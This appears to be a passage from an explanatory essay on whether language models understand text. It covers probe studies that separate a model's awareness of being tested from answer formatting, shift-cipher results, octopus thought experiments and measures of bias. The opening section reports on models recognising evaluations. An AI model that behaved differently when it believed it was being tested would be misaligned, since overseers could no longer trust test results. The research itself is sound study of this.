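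Model outputs sometimes include statements that the model is being tested, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning named the IAT. The test situation itself could prompt such a statement, but so could surface cues such as lettered answer options, which are common in exams and rare in ordinary requests. Comparing benchmark questions with real chats can't separate these explanations, because the two differ in both situation and format.

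*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) therefore varies them independently.

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Questions from standard benchmarks | Opening lines from a dataset of conversations used for testing |
| Real use | Requests for help in a benchmark format | Opening messages from real chats |

A probe that has found a signal of being tested should give the same result across each row, while one that has found the format should give the same result down each column. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) summarises work by Devbunova, who found that standard probes mostly track the format. When the training examples no longer linked format to situation, a probe recovered a signal of the situation. The casual test items are a weak point of the design because the opening line of a conversation may give even a careful reader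 no sign that it came from a test.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 models that received cues about a preferred answer. In 11 of them, fewer than 5% of the responses in any condition treated the task as a test. The average was 2.7% when the cue came in the user's message and 0.9% when it came from a tool the model had used. Despite these low rates, the models may still have recognised a test, since a model can represent something without mentioning it. To find out whether a remark about being tested reflects that recognition, researchers would have to add or remove the model's internal signal of being tested without changing the prompt, as Lindsey did with "bread", and see whether the remark appears and disappears accordingly.

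## Does passing these tests show understanding or only better statistics?

When a model remarks that it is being tested, the remark may come from familiar wording. A sceptic can apply the same explanation to every answer a model gives, including a correct answer about Daniel the nurse. The argument goes:

1. Language models learn only from which words occur together.
2. Whatever they learn that way is word association.
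3. Therefore no answer they give shows a grasp of what a text says.

Sceptics often call a model a "stochastic parrot", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. The published arguments for scepticism are more careful than that phrase, and some of them still hold even if the phrase is partly wrong.

### What models learn from

After learning from raw text, most current chatbots are trained further using people's judgments of their answers, and many also learn from images. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) limit their sceptical argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from other data, such as pairs of sentences labelled to show that one follows from the other.

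Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that later training changes much. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it can produce gibberish that earns a high score. Resnik compares removing bias under this constraint to squeezing a balloon, which only bulges somewhere else.

The sceptic's case is strongest for base models, but even their training text offers more than information about which words occur together. Word order also matters, as the two texts about Daniel and Maria show. Models also pick up indirect links. In Resnik's example, *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely appear in the same text, but "outnumbered" often appears with each of them. A model can learn from this shared word that both involve a small group facing a huge army.

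### Links and rules

Training a model on word sequences doesn't imply that it can learn only word associations. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, criticise a similar inference about grammar, which they call the String Statistics Strawman. They point out that learning language from sound doesn't mean people can represent only sounds.

A fixed link between two words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", has the same strength in every prompt, but a rule's output can depend on the prompt's content. One such rule is to find the sentence that defines a word and answer with the meaning given there.

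Suppose a prompt assigns a different one of ten meanings to each of ten words. There are 3,628,800 ways to do this (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1). A model with only fixed links between words and meanings would always favour the same meaning for a given word, so it would be right one time in ten across all the assignments. Making every word in the prompt more likely wouldn't help, because all ten meanings appear in every version. The rule of giving each word the meaning the prompt assigns it gets every assignment right, including those nobody has ever written down.

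Success with arbitrary definitions therefore requires more than fixed links, but the rule behind it may be as simple as copying whatever follows "means".

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tests that a model could not pass by copying or using familiar patterns alone. They described invented languages with unusual rules and gave no examples of correct output. In some tasks, the model translated into the invented language, and they checked its output against an answer key. In others, they checked whether a feature appeared because the prompt told the model to use it or merely because the prompt mentioned it. They tested each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without its reasoning mode.

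For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. The tasks were hard, and performance varied widely between models, so the results don't show that models follow such descriptions reliably. But the sceptic's claim covers everything a model learns from text, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as this kind of existence proof and say the results are not evidence of human-equivalent understanding.

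A sceptic can correctly reply that a rule learned from text is still statistics. Zimmerman and colleagues similarly note that nearly everything they discuss counts as pattern matching if the patterns can be abstract enough. But calling a computation statistical describes how the model acquired it, and leaves open whether the model uses what the prompt says.

### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence for the sceptic in *Embers of Autoregression*. They predicted that a system trained to predict text would do worse when the right answer is improbable as text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One such task was decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary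 sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of an answer proportional to a product:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the letters in the prompt, and the second measures how probable the answer is as ordinary text. If the correct answer fits the letters ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more probable as text, the wrong answer wins by ten to one. If the correct answer instead fits a million times better, it wins by 10,000 to one. The second factor therefore causes the most errors when the model is unsure what the letters spell. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models multiply these two numbers, only that the models' errors should look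 as if they did.

The 13% is also evidence against the sceptic. The jumbled sentences are extremely unlikely to have appeared in training, and a model could hardly guess one, so GPT-4 must have used the letters in the prompt to get any of them right.

The errors do call into question how general the model's method is. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 in the same way. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, tested all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three most common in web text and below 3% on all the others. When decoding a sentence with one uncommon shift, it turned a statement about a university professor into Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, though it too did especially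 well on the common shift of 13.

Reasoning mode reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. *Embers of Autoregression* also explicitly claims only that some tasks are harder for a model, not that they are impossible.

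### The octopus and the coconut

Even a model that followed every definition perfectly would not convince some sceptics, because they think meaning requires something that text can't supply. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey. In their view, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, which is about something outside language.

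Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends vague praise. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't give useful advice. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

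Bender and Koller's octopus story supports the claim that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, and the separate claim that its messages would eventually expose it as an impostor. They defend the second by arguing that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But only a system of fixed links would need to do that, and current chatbots can give sensible answers about bears and catapults.

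The claim about picking out coconuts doesn't depend on how well the octopus writes, and tests of redefinition don't bear on it either. If A announced that "moon" will now mean "coconut", a capable octopus could use "moon" correctly in every later message without ever having seen a coconut. It would be aware of the definition in the working sense, but Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood either word.

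They would say the same about translation. They write that if models trained separately on text in two languages learned to translate accurately between them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On this definition, success at a purely textual task need not be evidence of understanding, whereas answering questions about a photograph could be.

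### Meaning without coconuts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus story assumes, without showing, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful but has no object to point at. People also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one that is made of glass, exists only online or is larger than a house. In their view, meaning depends on a concept's role among other concepts. In the case of a stamp, someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that a postal service will deliver the letter. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

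On this view, called conceptual role theory, the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut" but not other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't settle what a model means by examining only its training data or design, and have to study how its internal states relate to one another. They don't claim that models' concepts match human ones perfectly.

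Their view leaves the sceptic less to object to, but it also makes the tests harder to pass. A word's role consists of many connections, and a redefinition should change them together. If "doctor" means "forest", a doctor can burn down, contains trees and can't write a prescription. A model that answers "forest" when asked for a related word has shown only one of these connections. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also questions whether a model's inferences resemble those the theory describes at all.

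Another reply is that reference matters, but not every speaker needs contact with the object. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that uses those names. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that models may gain the ability to refer from the same community through its texts.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. This objection doesn't depend on contact with objects. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the equipment, yet what she said seems false, because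 her intention fixed which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every expression needs intentions of this kind to have a meaning. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from models' outputs.

The objection's weak point is its claim that models lack the relevant intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think a model has a form of intent if an internal representation of meaning produces its words. The activation experiments on "bank" found internal states that favour one sense of the word over another and affect the answer. More experiments of the same type won't settle whether such a state counts as an intention, because that dispute is philosophical. In any case, the objection concerns what a model's words mean, not whether the model registers the words it receives. A model could connect Daniel with "nurse" and therefore write "he" even if, strictly speaking,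 its "he" referred to no one.

### What "nurse" means and what nurses are like

Resnik worries that a model can't tell which of the things it has learned about a word are part of the word's meaning. The table uses three of Resnik's statements, all statistically true in the United States today.

| Statement | Status | If a text says otherwise about Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker | Part of the definition | The text contradicts itself |
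| A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work | Merely common, and acceptable to use | Daniel's uniform is unusual |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | Merely common, and often wrong to act on | Daniel wears a suit |

According to Resnik, training gives a model no basis for separating associations that come from a word's meaning from those that come from social facts. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of what the word means, and near "she" because of who currently does the job, but both are just frequent patterns in the text. The distinction matters because it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

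Resnik also proposes a measure of bias in the neutral sense of relying on prior leanings. It is the inverse of how far an input *a* moves the probabilities of the outputs *o*:

bias = 1 / D, where D = Σ P(o | a) × log [P(o | a) / P(o)]

D has the same form as the persuasion score for a passage. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 90% for a nurse in general. If the name Daniel lowers that probability to 10%, D is 1.76 nats and the bias is 0.57. If the name lowers it only to 80%, D is 0.044 nats and the bias is about 22.5.

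For harmful bias, Resnik compares a model's outputs with and without information that it would be wrong to use, such as a person's gender. The printed formula again takes the inverse of D, so a model whose outputs didn't depend on gender at all would get an infinite score for harmful bias. Using D itself fits Resnik's description better, because the score then rises as the information changes the output more.

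Text does contain some evidence that separates definitions from common facts. For example, "male nurse" is an ordinary phrase, while "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" needs an explanation. Training text also includes dictionaries and arguments about stereotypes. Treating the two kinds of fact differently may help a model predict all of this well. The experiment with invented capitals showed that models can learn more from text than which words go together, though it didn't compare definitions with common facts. Resnik concedes that the argument is not a proof, but asks for evidence beyond a model's own answers, since a model can describe a distinction that its internal representations don't reflect.

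Resnik suggests that models represent a word's stable meaning separately from facts that depend on context, but this would solve only part of the problem. For the word "nurse", it would separate healthcare work from clothing, but not blue uniforms from dresses, because neither is part of the definition. Whether a fact is acceptable to use also depends on the task. The share of nurses who are women is relevant to a workforce report but not to a hiring decision. Resnik recognises the need for explicit rules about which information may inform which decisions, but these rules cannot be derived from a definition of "nurse".

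The argument is therefore strongest where a text leaves something out. If a prompt doesn't say who the nurse is, a model may fill the gap with a stereotype. If the prompt says that Daniel is the nurse, the model can use that statement whether or not it can tell definitions from common facts.

### Interference in people

Learned associations also interfere with people's answers. In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word "red" appears in green ink. They know both colours and understand the instruction, but reading is so well practised that it is hard to suppress. Belief bias is a similar effect in reasoning. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true. But the same reasoning would show that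 cats are flowers, since they also need water, so the argument is invalid.

Piantadosi and Hill report that larger models reproduce this human tendency more closely than smaller ones. People understand the word "red" despite such interference, so interference doesn't prove a lack of understanding. A model that gives the right answer by a smaller margin may likewise have registered the prompt.

A sceptic can reasonably reply that we have plenty of evidence, apart from the Stroop test, that people understand colour words, while whether a model understands them is still in dispute. The comparison with people answers one argument against understanding in models, but it isn't evidence that they understand.

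McCoy and colleagues add that tests designed for people can make models look more human than they are. A task can often be done wrong in many ways, and a test built around human mistakes may miss the others. They recommend working out which errors a model's training should produce before comparing those errors with people's. GPT-4's failures on ciphers look unlike Stroop interference, since its accuracy collapsed when the shift changed from a common number to a rare one. o1-preview's results on acronyms are closer to the human pattern. Its accuracy was almost the same on the rare version, but it wrote far more tokens before answering. But token counts are an imperfect counterpart to reaction times, and o1-preview's accuracy still fell on harder versions of some other rare tasks.

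Resnik rejects the comparison between models and people for practical reasons. People have long experience of one another's biases and some ways of countering them, whereas a model's biases can appear where nobody expects them. Developers can also choose to build a different system. These are good reasons not to excuse a model's errors because people make them too, but they aren't evidence about whether the model has registered its prompt.

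Tests can also hold models to a standard that most people wouldn't meet. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a prompt from another research group that defines "glart" as both the name of alien creatures and a word for the action of pleasing, then asks whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer, because the prompt leaves unclear whether the subject or the object does the pleasing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and pointed out this ambiguity. Futrell and Mahowald don't endorse judging models by single prompts, but the example shows why a model's failure means little until people have tried the same question. McCoy and colleagues suspect that how common a task is would affect people less than models, but they didn't test people on their ciphers.
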